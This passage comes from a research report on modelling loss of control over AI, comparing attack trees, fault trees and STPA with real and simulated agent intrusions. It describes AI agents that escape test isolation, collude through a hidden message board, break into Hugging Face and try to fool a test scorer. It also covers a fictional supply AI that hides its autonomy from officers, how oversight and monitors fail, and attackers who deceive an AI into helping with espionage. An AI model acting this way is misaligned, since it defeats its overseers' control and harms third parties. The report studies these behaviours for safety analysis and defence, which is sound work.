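The conceptual objection is strong for the power-seeking agent but much weaker for institutional compromise, as Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge. If a defence ministry installs an AI to manage its supplies, investigators know the AI's official purpose, its access and the people it reports to, and can start from there, much as they would with a human insider. The study treats institutional compromise as the more urgent case because it requires no ability that AI systems lack today.

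### Needs that many goals share

An analyst may not have to know the AI's goal. An AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make money would both get further with more computing power, and neither could continue if someone switched it off. Instrumental convergence is the argument that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Bostrom's claim that an AI would try to keep its existing goals is one instance. The power-seeking agent in the Arcadia study is another, since it does harm only as a side effect of gathering resources.

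Given this argument, the analyst can put "the AI keeps running after its operators have tried to stop it" at the root of the tree, instead of "the AI achieves its goal", and work backwards from there. One tree then covers every goal that depends on that event.

The root must not be too specific. "The AI copies its own weights to an outside computer" would be a poor choice, because an agent might only need to keep its access to models that commercial providers run. Bollinger and colleagues expect keeping access to matter more as AI systems gain more of their ability from the computing power they use while working. Under the broader root, both routes go below an OR gate.

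*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power. The list doesn't depend on the AI's goal. Since all five are necessary, they belong under an AND gate, and cutting off any one would stop the AI from operating globally. But Gruetzemacher adds that some of the five would each be enough for an AI to survive in one area. The tree for local survival therefore has an OR gate, and a defence that prevents a global takeover might still let an AI survive locally.

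Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, start from the AI's surroundings instead of its goals. They look at where an operator deploys a system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, because researchers know so little about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. Before giving an AI a new tool, the operator should consider every action the tool makes possible and what could go wrong. An AI with an e-mail account can send confidential files to the wrong person whether it is misaligned or faulty. Stix and colleagues count both misalignment and malfunctions as possible triggers of loss of control.

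AIs with different goals tend to need the same things, but there are exceptions. An AI with a small or short-lived goal may already have everything it needs, and so may one that an institution has put in charge of something important. If 80 percent of the harmful goals an AI might have required extra resources, a perfect barrier against acquiring them would do nothing about the other 20 percent, and a tree with resource acquisition as its root would omit those goals.

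Acquiring resources also does not prove that an AI has a harmful goal, since agents often need more computing power for legitimate work. According to the Arcadia interviews, a rogue agent's use of computing power would be hard to distinguish from ordinary automated traffic.

### Which way do omissions push the result?

Even with a good root, the analyst will probably leave something out. The effect depends on the gate:

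- If a branch is missing under an OR gate, the tree understates the risk and overstates the capability an AI needs.
- If a condition is missing under an AND gate, the tree overstates the risk and understates the capability an AI needs.

Omitting a route may also make no difference. For example, it doesn't change the estimate of the required capability if the missing route is harder than those already in the tree. But an omission can't make takeover look easier than it is.

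Suppose an AI has to obtain outside computing power and then keep it for a month unnoticed. It can obtain it by route 1, which requires skill level 4 and works 20 percent of the time, or by route 2, which requires level 2 and works 30 percent of the time. Staying unnoticed requires level 3 and works half the time. The numbers are invented, the events are independent, and the AI can try both routes. The complete tree gives a risk of (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) × 0.5, or 22 percent.

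| What the analyst includes | Chance of success | Lowest sufficient skill |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 22% | 3 |
| Everything except route 2 | 10% | 4 |
| Everything except staying unnoticed | 44% | 2 |
| Only route 1 | 20% | 4 |

In the last row, the two omissions nearly cancel out, so the risk looks almost right even though half the tree is missing and the skill level is wrong. A plausible total is therefore no evidence that a tree is complete.

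If the analyst leaves route 2 out of the tree, a defender who blocks route 1 would appear to have eliminated the risk, when 15 percent would remain. If the analyst forgets that the AI has to stay unnoticed, the defender overlooks the one place where a single barrier would cover both routes.

That barrier would also cover routes nobody has thought of, because the AI would need level 3 to stay unnoticed however easy the route was. An analyst can therefore use conditions that every route shares to set a minimum skill level without a complete list of routes. This works only if the conditions are necessary. If the AI could carry on after people noticed it, the minimum would be wrong, and the mistake would have the same effect as leaving out a branch.

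Which kind of omission is more likely depends on the tree. A tree based on a catalogue of known methods probably lacks branches, because a capable AI may find new methods, while one based on a brief argument for takeover probably lacks conditions. Chin observes, for example, that such arguments seldom describe the physical steps.

An analyst can add an "other" box, as Barrett and Baum did, to test how much an unlisted route would matter. In the example, a third route with a 10 percent chance of working would raise the risk from 22 to about 25 percent, and one with a 50 percent chance would raise it to 36 percent. The analyst can't know which figure is right, but can check whether the best defence would change.

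### Losing control without an attack

An attack tree needs an attacker's goal at its root, but people can lose control of an AI that isn't attacking anyone. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, which comes from how people and AI systems work together. People may depend on AI for so long that they lose essential skills or can't agree to switch it off. Several AI systems may interact too quickly for anyone to intervene, or their competition for energy or money may escalate out of control.

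*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) reports two similar distinctions from earlier research. (Steve Barrett, the lead author, is not the Barrett who co-wrote ASI-PATH.) Loss of control is active if an AI undermines its overseers and passive if people stop supervising it properly. It can also be decisive, as in a quick and open takeover, or accumulative, with problems building up until something triggers the loss of control. These distinctions are independent, since an AI could undermine its overseers over several years.

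The Arcadia study's fictional defence ministry loses control of its supply system gradually:

1. Under economic and political pressure, the ministry quickly gives an AI access to its inventories, purchasing, transport and budgets.
2. The AI pursues its efficiency targets and begins rerouting supplies according to its own assessment of threats.
3. When officers question its decisions, it gives explanations that satisfy them but hide how much it is deciding by itself.
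4. Over six months, the supply chain comes to depend on its decisions, so overriding them would disrupt operations.
5. When fighting breaks out, forward positions lack supplies and nobody can reverse the changes quickly.

The ministry gave the AI all the access it uses, so a defender waiting for the first step of an intrusion would never see one.

Bollinger and colleagues conclude that people check an agent's work less carefully as the agent proves useful, and gradually hand over authority they never intended to give. They therefore want monitors to watch how people respond to the AI as well as what the AI does. A human's approval is weak evidence of oversight. They cite reports that officers in armed conflicts approved an AI targeting system's output in as little as 20 seconds.

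Harm from authorised access can also be sudden. According to the study, in December 2025 an Amazon Web Services coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

The study also cites Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who argue that steady improvements in AI could erode human influence over society even if no AI seeks power. Such a gradual loss of influence is much harder to study than a single ministry. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their analysis because it is so uncertain.

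An analyst could draw a fault tree with "nobody can override the AI" as its top event, but filling in the causes would be harder. A basic event either happens or doesn't, while a reviewer who reads a little less carefully each month doesn't fail on any particular day. The analyst would have to decide how careless the reading must be to count as failure, and the result of the analysis might depend heavily on that choice.

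### STPA step by step

STPA, the main alternative, is based on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She treats safety as a question of control, not just of reliable parts. Suppose a thermostat hangs above a lamp. The lamp warms it, the thermostat turns the heating off, and the pipes in the next room freeze. Every part works properly, but the thermostat is controlling the heating based on a misleading temperature.

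In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. They set aside fault trees, event trees and bow-ties because these methods trace accidents to failed components and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

Fault trees can also include events that don't involve broken components. An analyst can write "the stop command arrives too late" as a basic event, and many of the events in ASI-PATH are of this kind. STPA's advantage is that it gives analysts a procedure for identifying such events.

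For their study, Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic company from public documents. They assumed that it already had access controls, monitoring, human code review and restrictions on what at least some agents can do.

STPA begins with losses, the outcomes that the people responsible for a system consider unacceptable. The study lists six, including stolen intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. It then identifies eight hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss under bad conditions. In one, the safeguards don't match what the model can do. In another, the agent works faster than its overseers can notice a problem and intervene. Reversing a hazard gives a safety rule. For example, the first hazard becomes the rule that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities.

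The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. In the study, the agent is both a controller and something people control, because it can write code and run commands, and both the software engineers and the safety team can stop it.

Looking for missing controllers can be useful in itself. Carlucci and colleagues applied a related method to AI companies' published safety frameworks and other public sources. They found mention of someone with the authority to expand a deployment before a full audit, but of nobody with the authority to cut one back. Someone inside the companies may well have that authority, but outsiders can't check.

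In the third step, the analyst examines every command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the safety team's command to stop one running copy of the agent, the results are:

| What goes wrong | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The agent is producing harmful output, and the team doesn't stop it |
| The team gives it unnecessarily | The team stops an agent that is working normally |
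| The timing is wrong | The team stops the agent after it has already produced harmful output |
| The duration is wrong | None |

The last step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. The study gives four for a stop command that arrives too late:

- The team recognises the danger, but its decision procedure takes too long.
- The warning sits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the team.
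- The warning is there, but a mass of routine data hides it.
- Other automated systems have already picked up the harmful output before the command arrives.

The team, the monitoring system and the stop command can all work as designed and still be too slow. Public documents suggest that a person may not review an interaction until about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take another 180 actions in that time.

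Carlucci and colleagues recommend slowing the agent down or holding back its output until its overseers have caught up. Neither measure requires knowing what the agent wants or which route it would take, so STPA is useful when both are unknown, though the analyst still has to know which losses to prevent.

Barrett and colleagues offer a table of causes that safety staff can use as prompts in the later steps of STPA. To build it, they went through each part of a simple control system, such as the controller or the sensors, and asked how an advanced AI could lead to a loss of control there. One entry describes an AI whose goals differ from those its designers intended and which obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. They expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent, because people and AI systems work at such different speeds.

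### How working controls can drift

STPA can reveal weaknesses in the controls a company has designed. To study how good controls deteriorate, Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts use it to find harm that arises from ordinary variation in people's work, without any single step failing. The study describes four patterns:

- Permissions, monitoring and review all loosen together, because they respond to the same pressure to work faster.
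- The company upgrades its model overnight but keeps monitoring settings that suited the old one.
- The agent's own code gradually becomes the standard by which people judge its later code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

Controls that loosen together are a slow form of common-cause failure. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10 percent of dangerous changes at first and 30 percent two years later. The chance that a dangerous change gets past all three rises from 0.1 to 2.7 percent, a 27-fold increase, even though each check still catches 70 percent of them. An analyst who put the original rates in a fault tree would have to keep measuring the miss rates.

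These patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed them in a real company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the team had only public descriptions of how people are supposed to work. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls.

### What STPA doesn't provide

STPA doesn't produce probabilities. In the coding-agent study, a language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, and another copy of the model grouped them into 35 general types. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately didn't rank these types. In the pressure tank example, a fault tree showed that one relay accounted for 86 percent of the risk. A manager with 35 unranked types of scenario has no comparable guide to what to fix first.

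They reply that estimates from public information would give a false impression of precision, so they leave the ranking to people inside a company who have its incident history and know how much monitoring and review it does. This is reasonable as long as someone does the ranking. Money for safeguards is limited, so a company that never compares its scenarios will still end up spending more on some than on others.

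STPA doesn't supply a model of an opponent either. The study's scenarios include misleading feedback, an agent that acts quickly when it detects a shutdown signal, and one that finds a way around a restriction. But none includes an opponent that compares these options and picks the best one, so the analysis can't predict which route an AI would switch to after a defender blocked another.

*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay named after Leveson's book, offers a partial answer. It applies her approach to AI and describes four abilities that anyone controlling a system needs: sensing what is happening, understanding it, deciding and acting. A capable AI can "act back" on the people and institutions that are supposed to control it. It might tamper with the logs a company relies on, influence a regulator's decisions, or copy itself so that nobody can switch it off. Every weakness in a control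 loop is therefore also a place to attack, and one breach can make the next easier. The essay describes loss of control as a gradual process, often involving vicious cycles, rather than a single decisive moment.

That shows a defender where an AI could apply pressure, but predicting where it would do so still requires a decision tree, a game or another model of the AI's choices. An analyst could combine the methods by using STPA to discover that a stop command might arrive too late, adding that event to an attack–defence tree, and then checking whether an AI could gain by causing the delay.

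STPA doesn't guarantee a complete list of hazards either, and Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis technique that does. Two teams may also draw different control structures for the same company. The framework from Barrett and colleagues covers a simple case in which people control a process that contains an AI. It leaves out people who deliberately subvert the controls, and collusion between AI agents in separate systems.

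They also leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. If nobody could control such a system, there would be no effective control structure to draw. They say that trying to draw one could still be useful, because it might show designers that the system is uncontrollable and that they shouldn't build it.

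## What do tests and real intrusions by AI agents show about the fit?

AI agents now carry out long attacks on simulated and real networks, so an analyst can compare attack trees, kill chains and fault trees with what agents have done. Researchers can count every step of a simulated attack but have to reconstruct a real one from logs and messages.

### A 32-step simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers in four sections. A model has to complete 32 steps to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start and tells it to attack. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

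AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) compares several models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two that got furthest were both Anthropic's, and one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first model to finish the attack. In May, AISI added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
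|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given here | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Not given here | 6 of 10 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the chance of completing the attack would be p³², where p is the chance of success at each step. A completion rate of 30 percent would then mean p is about 96.3 percent, and a rate of 60 percent would mean p is about 98.4 percent.

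| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

On these assumptions, an improvement of only two percentage points per step doubles the completion rate. Researchers who tested the steps separately could easily miss that improvement, because in 50 single-step trials the older version of Mythos Preview would fail about twice and the newer one about once.

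But ten attempts per model is a small sample. If the two versions were equally capable and completed nine of their 20 attempts between them, their totals would differ by three or more by chance about 37 percent of the time.

### Why the 32 steps are neither equal nor independent

The average number of steps completed gives a rough check on the assumption that every step is equally likely to succeed. With a 96.3 percent chance of success at each step, a model would complete about 18 steps on average before failing or finishing, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its seven unfinished attempts must therefore have reached about step 18 on average, compared with about step 12 if the assumption held.

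A single bottleneck fits the results better. If step 19 succeeded 30 percent of the time and the other 31 steps always succeeded, a model would finish 30 percent of its attempts and average about 22 steps. The results for Opus 4.6 weakly support this too. If every step were equally likely to succeed, its average of 16 steps would imply about two completions in ten attempts, but it had none.

The real network probably has several hard steps instead of one, but forecasts still depend on how evenly the difficulty is spread. If all the steps are equally hard, a model has to improve a little at each of them to finish more often. But a model held back by a single step could go from finishing 30 percent of its attempts to nearly all of them once it learns that step, a jump that a developer relying on the 96.3 percent figure would not expect.

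The steps also depend on one another. A model that misreads the network early may carry the mistake into every later step, and tokens it uses on step 5 can't be used on step 25. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the 100-million-token limit, and expects it would get further with more. Each step's chance of success therefore depends partly on how much the operator spends on tokens.

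The figure also depends on how finely AISI divided the attack. If it had counted eight larger steps instead of 32, the same completion rates would give 86 and 94 percent per step. An analyst therefore shouldn't use the 96.3 percent from this test in a kill chain with a different number of stages.

Both simulated networks lack defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alarm, and AISI still described them this way in July 2026. If each step had a 2 percent chance of raising an alarm that ended the attempt, the newer version's completion rate would fall from 60 to about 31 percent. The results therefore show what a model can carry out once it is inside a weakly defended network and has been told to attack, but not how likely it is to get in or to attack unprompted.

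### An espionage campaign with human directors

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes real attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers used Anthropic's model, Claude, and Anthropic attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

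The campaign had six phases:

1. The human operators chose the targets.
2. Claude mapped the targets' systems.
3. Claude looked for weaknesses and tested them.
4. Claude collected login credentials and used them to move through the networks.
5. Claude gathered data and sorted it by its value as intelligence.
6. Claude documented the work, so that other people could take over.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

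A kill chain suits this case well. The intrusion's phases largely match Lockheed Martin's seven stages, in roughly the same order, and the goal was ordinary espionage. An analyst could have drawn most of the attack tree beforehand, changing only some of the steps done by humans to steps done by Claude.

The standard kill chain leaves out the AI provider because it describes an intrusion into the victim's network. The operators first had to get Claude to cooperate, so they claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences and divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. An analyst would have to add this as a stage before reconnaissance and include Anthropic as an extra defender. Checking each request separately wasn't enough to stop the campaign, but the operators' sustained activity eventually exposed them.

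An ordinary chain also assumes that a step either succeeds or fails. Claude sometimes reported false successes, such as obtaining credentials that didn't work. The operators had to check its claims, which slowed them down. An analyst could represent this by adding verification as a separate step. A model that made fewer false claims would need less human help.

All the evidence comes from Anthropic, which could see how the group used Claude but not what else it did. Anthropic doesn't say at which phase the unsuccessful intrusions failed, so nobody can use the campaign to estimate a success rate for each phase.

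### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, without being told to, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. METR's investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

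The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to break into a program using one particular weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

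The agents were supposed to work separately, but on 8 July some began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Looking back, an analyst can arrange the main events as a chain:

1. The agents found a way to communicate.
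2. They used the software service to get around the isolation and reach the internet.
3. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials, which were already exposed online.
4. They got into Hugging Face's production systems.
5. They widened their access, going from their first command there to administrator-level control in under 13 hours.
6. They copied private data and code.

The attack was less orderly than this list suggests. METR found that the agents were pursuing several projects at once, mostly aimed at deceiving the test's automated scorer, and that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of them. OpenAI concludes that defenders should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks "proceed linearly".

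### Missed chances

A kill chain is most useful here for finding the points where OpenAI could have intervened. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | By 17 June, agents were coordinating through another copy of the software service |
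| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed that route, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test, six days after Hugging Face had cut off access |

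An analyst who had placed the events of May and June on a kill chain would have seen agents progress from talking to one another to controlling a service that connected them to the outside. The people handling each alert did not see this progression. On 5 July, the incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

OpenAI's repair also blocked one route through the stage but left others open. On 8 July, the day after testing resumed, agents used other means to reach the internet and set up a new message board. They may not have planned this in response to the repair. The internal research model behind most of the attack had been in training while earlier agents were using the service to communicate and get online, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behaviour.

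A fault tree could also have revealed that several apparently separate restrictions depended on the same software service, which supplied the agents' packages, carried their messages and gave them a way out. An analyst would have found this common cause only if they broke down "the agents have no internet access" further instead of treating it as a single basic event. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective.

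It is also hard to tell which barrier stopped the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped running at about the same time, and METR doesn't know why. Activity had therefore already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. An analyst who credited the lockout alone would overestimate how effective it was.

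### A goal that nobody would have put at the root

The agents apparently wanted a passing score on a test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report gives much the same explanation. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

METR's investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and the AI they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models involved in the attack. The evidence favours METR's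 account, but many agents probably had both motives.

An attack tree with "the AI seeks power" at its root would have had the wrong goal. A tree built from needs that many goals share would have worked better, because the agents did seek internet access, credentials and outside computing power. But an analyst would still have had little reason to include Hugging Face, since its connection to the test was that it might hold useful information.

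The agents were also wrong about what they needed to do to pass. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer for any task, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained this way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answer.

This is a problem for the rule that the attacker takes the best available route. On an accurate attack tree, the best route to a passing score was to submit the generated answer, which wouldn't have involved Hugging Face. The agents took a much harder route because of a false belief, and that route caused the harm. Assuming the best route gives an upper limit on the attacker's chance of reaching the goal, but not on the damage done to others along the way. To estimate that damage, the analyst also has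 to consider what the AI might wrongly believe, as adversarial risk analysis allows.

### Agents that pool their discoveries

A kill chain usually follows one attacker through all the stages, but the agents at OpenAI divided the work. They could post useful findings for each other, so one agent could, for example, use credentials that another had found.

Pooling discoveries can have a very large effect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attack requires two rare discoveries, and that each of 1,200 agents has an independent 0.1 percent chance of making each one. If the agents work alone, a single agent has to make both, and the chance that at least one does is about 0.12 percent. If they share what they find, the two discoveries can come from different agents, and the chance that the group gets both is about 49 percent.

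Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this. The agents' communication channel would be a good place for a barrier, since cutting it would lower the chance in the example from 49 percent back to 0.12 percent.

Sharing also changed how the agents behaved. METR describes agents risking failure on their own tasks to get information for the others, and coordinators assigning work to particular agents. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. It is less sure how much the coordination helped overall, because the agents also got in one another's way and had not found a general method of fooling the scorer by 13 July.

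### A safety test as the starting point

Analysts usually draw tests as barriers. In the June 2026 bow-tie, for example, "safety tests and audits" is a safeguard that fails half the time. But at OpenAI, the intrusion began in a test, which gave capable agents a reason to look for shortcuts, large budgets for doing so and fewer safeguards than a released product would have.

An analyst could place the test on both sides of the bow-tie, as a barrier against releasing a dangerous model and as a possible cause of an accident. In that diagram, running more tests would not automatically lower the risk.

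The reduced safeguards also limit what the incident shows about released products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and software for coding agents could cut the tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1 percent of its level in the test. This is OpenAI's own result and needs independent confirmation, but it is a good reason not to assume that released products would behave as the agents did in July.

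The table compares the two real cases.

| | Espionage campaign (2025) | Hugging Face intrusion (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets | Human operators | The agents |
| Apparent aim | Intelligence | A passing score, mainly by understanding the scorer |
| Starting point | Outside the victims' networks | A test environment inside OpenAI |
| What a kill chain captures | The phases and the points where people gave approval | The growth in access and the missed chances to stop it |
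| What a standard chain leaves out | Deceiving the AI, and the provider's role as a defender | The unforeseen aim, the pooling of discoveries and the test as a cause |

### Why neither case was a takeover

In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and made the main decisions, so it was misuse of an AI. The agents at OpenAI, by contrast, acted against their developer's intentions, and for several days nobody there was restraining them, which was a partial and temporary loss of control. They never held decisive power over anyone. Hugging Face was still able to lock them out, and OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what was happening.

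The incident doesn't show that the agents were pursuing lasting power, or that they would have caused worse harm to reach their goals. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of more severe harm. The investigators also relied on data OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

An analyst also can't turn the 700 agents into a failure rate, because they read one another's messages and most ran on the same model. They were closer to one large failure than to 700 independent ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These incidents are evidence of a wider problem, but calculating a rate would also require the number of runs without incident.

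Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence. That is a reasonable personal judgement about what more capable agents might do, but we can't estimate the probability of takeover from two cases. We also can't conclude from them that people will usually regain control in time, because undiscovered intrusions would be missing from the record.

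## Can these models be checked, and what decisions can they support?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Loss of control is one of the risks the code covers, so some developers now have a regulatory reason to model how it might happen.

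Companies that sign the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code commit to a full assessment before they release a model. They identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable, using criteria they have to justify. If a risk isn't acceptable, they add safeguards and assess it again. The chairs who led the drafting had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

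Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for systemic risk modelling with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define the term, and they found no consensus on which methods qualify. The definition matters because the Code's opening principles let a company use a less advanced method only if it conclusively rules out the risk. The European Commission's AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that tries to keep the Code's application consistent. Companies may also comply by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. A regulator may therefore have to judge a company's model of loss of control without an agreed standard for such models.

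### SaferAI's six steps

One of the most developed candidates comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. This is the baseline.
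4. Choose measurable signs of an AI's ability, such as its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from the experts' ranges many times over.

The second step gives a simple formula:

Expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

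As an invented example, suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI attracts 50 more groups and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected damage rises to $45 million. The aim is to produce a statement such as "if a model scores above X, expected annual damage will probably exceed $1 billion", which a regulator could compare with a limit.

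### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. In all nine, the attackers are people using AI as a tool.

The team decided against attack trees because a tree drawn for one "typical" network would miss the variety of real ones, little data exists on particular network set-ups, and experts would have to estimate too many numbers. They used the 14 tactics of MITRE ATT&CK instead, and generally included a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The tactics therefore sit under one large AND gate, with each probability conditional on success at the previous tactic. For tactics with alternative techniques beneath them, the team used an OR gate if an attacker could try all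 the techniques and a CHOICE gate if the attacker could try only one.

The AI scores came from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each factor, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. They imagined an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, then estimated, for example, how likely a ransomware group with that AI would be to get into a company's network. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers online and revised them.

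Collecting estimates from experts is slow. A single scenario had ten factors and five tasks, so each expert had to produce 50 estimates, with reasons. The team approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human expert looked through its answers for implausible values.

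With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most in the amateur fraud scenario. The main factor behind the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Stronger models have appeared since, so the "current" results are a year out of date.

The ransomware scenario allows a comparison between the human experts and the language model. The language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15 percent away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. The risk estimates from the other eight models may therefore be too low, as the team acknowledges.

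Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would get in the way of such skilled attackers. This is possible, but the team found that the arithmetic also contributed. It calculated the average of an uncertain quantity as:

Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

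Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 100. The average is 23.5. If the language model then estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 12, with a range of 8 to 16, the average is 12. The most likely value has risen by a fifth, but the average has fallen by almost half, only because the second range is narrower. Some of the apparent benefit to defenders may come from this effect.

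The models also cover defenders in much less detail than attackers. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that AI can greatly improve defences too, and that its net effect on cybercrime could even be positive. Barrett, Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative. They think the results can help set priorities, but advise against basing decisions directly on the numbers without further validation.

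### What a takeover model would lack

Murray and colleagues intend the method for loss of control as well as cyberattacks. Cybercrime data are poor, since attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet, but some exist for every factor in the formula.

| Factor | Cybercrime | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Police and security firms have identified many groups | No known AI system has set out to take over |
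| Attempts per year | Partial records, mainly of attacks that someone detected | None recorded |
| Chance of success at each step | Past intrusions, benchmarks and expert judgement | Tests of some early steps; judgement for the rest |
| Damage per success | Ransoms and recovery costs | No measured losses, and no obvious price for permanent loss of control |

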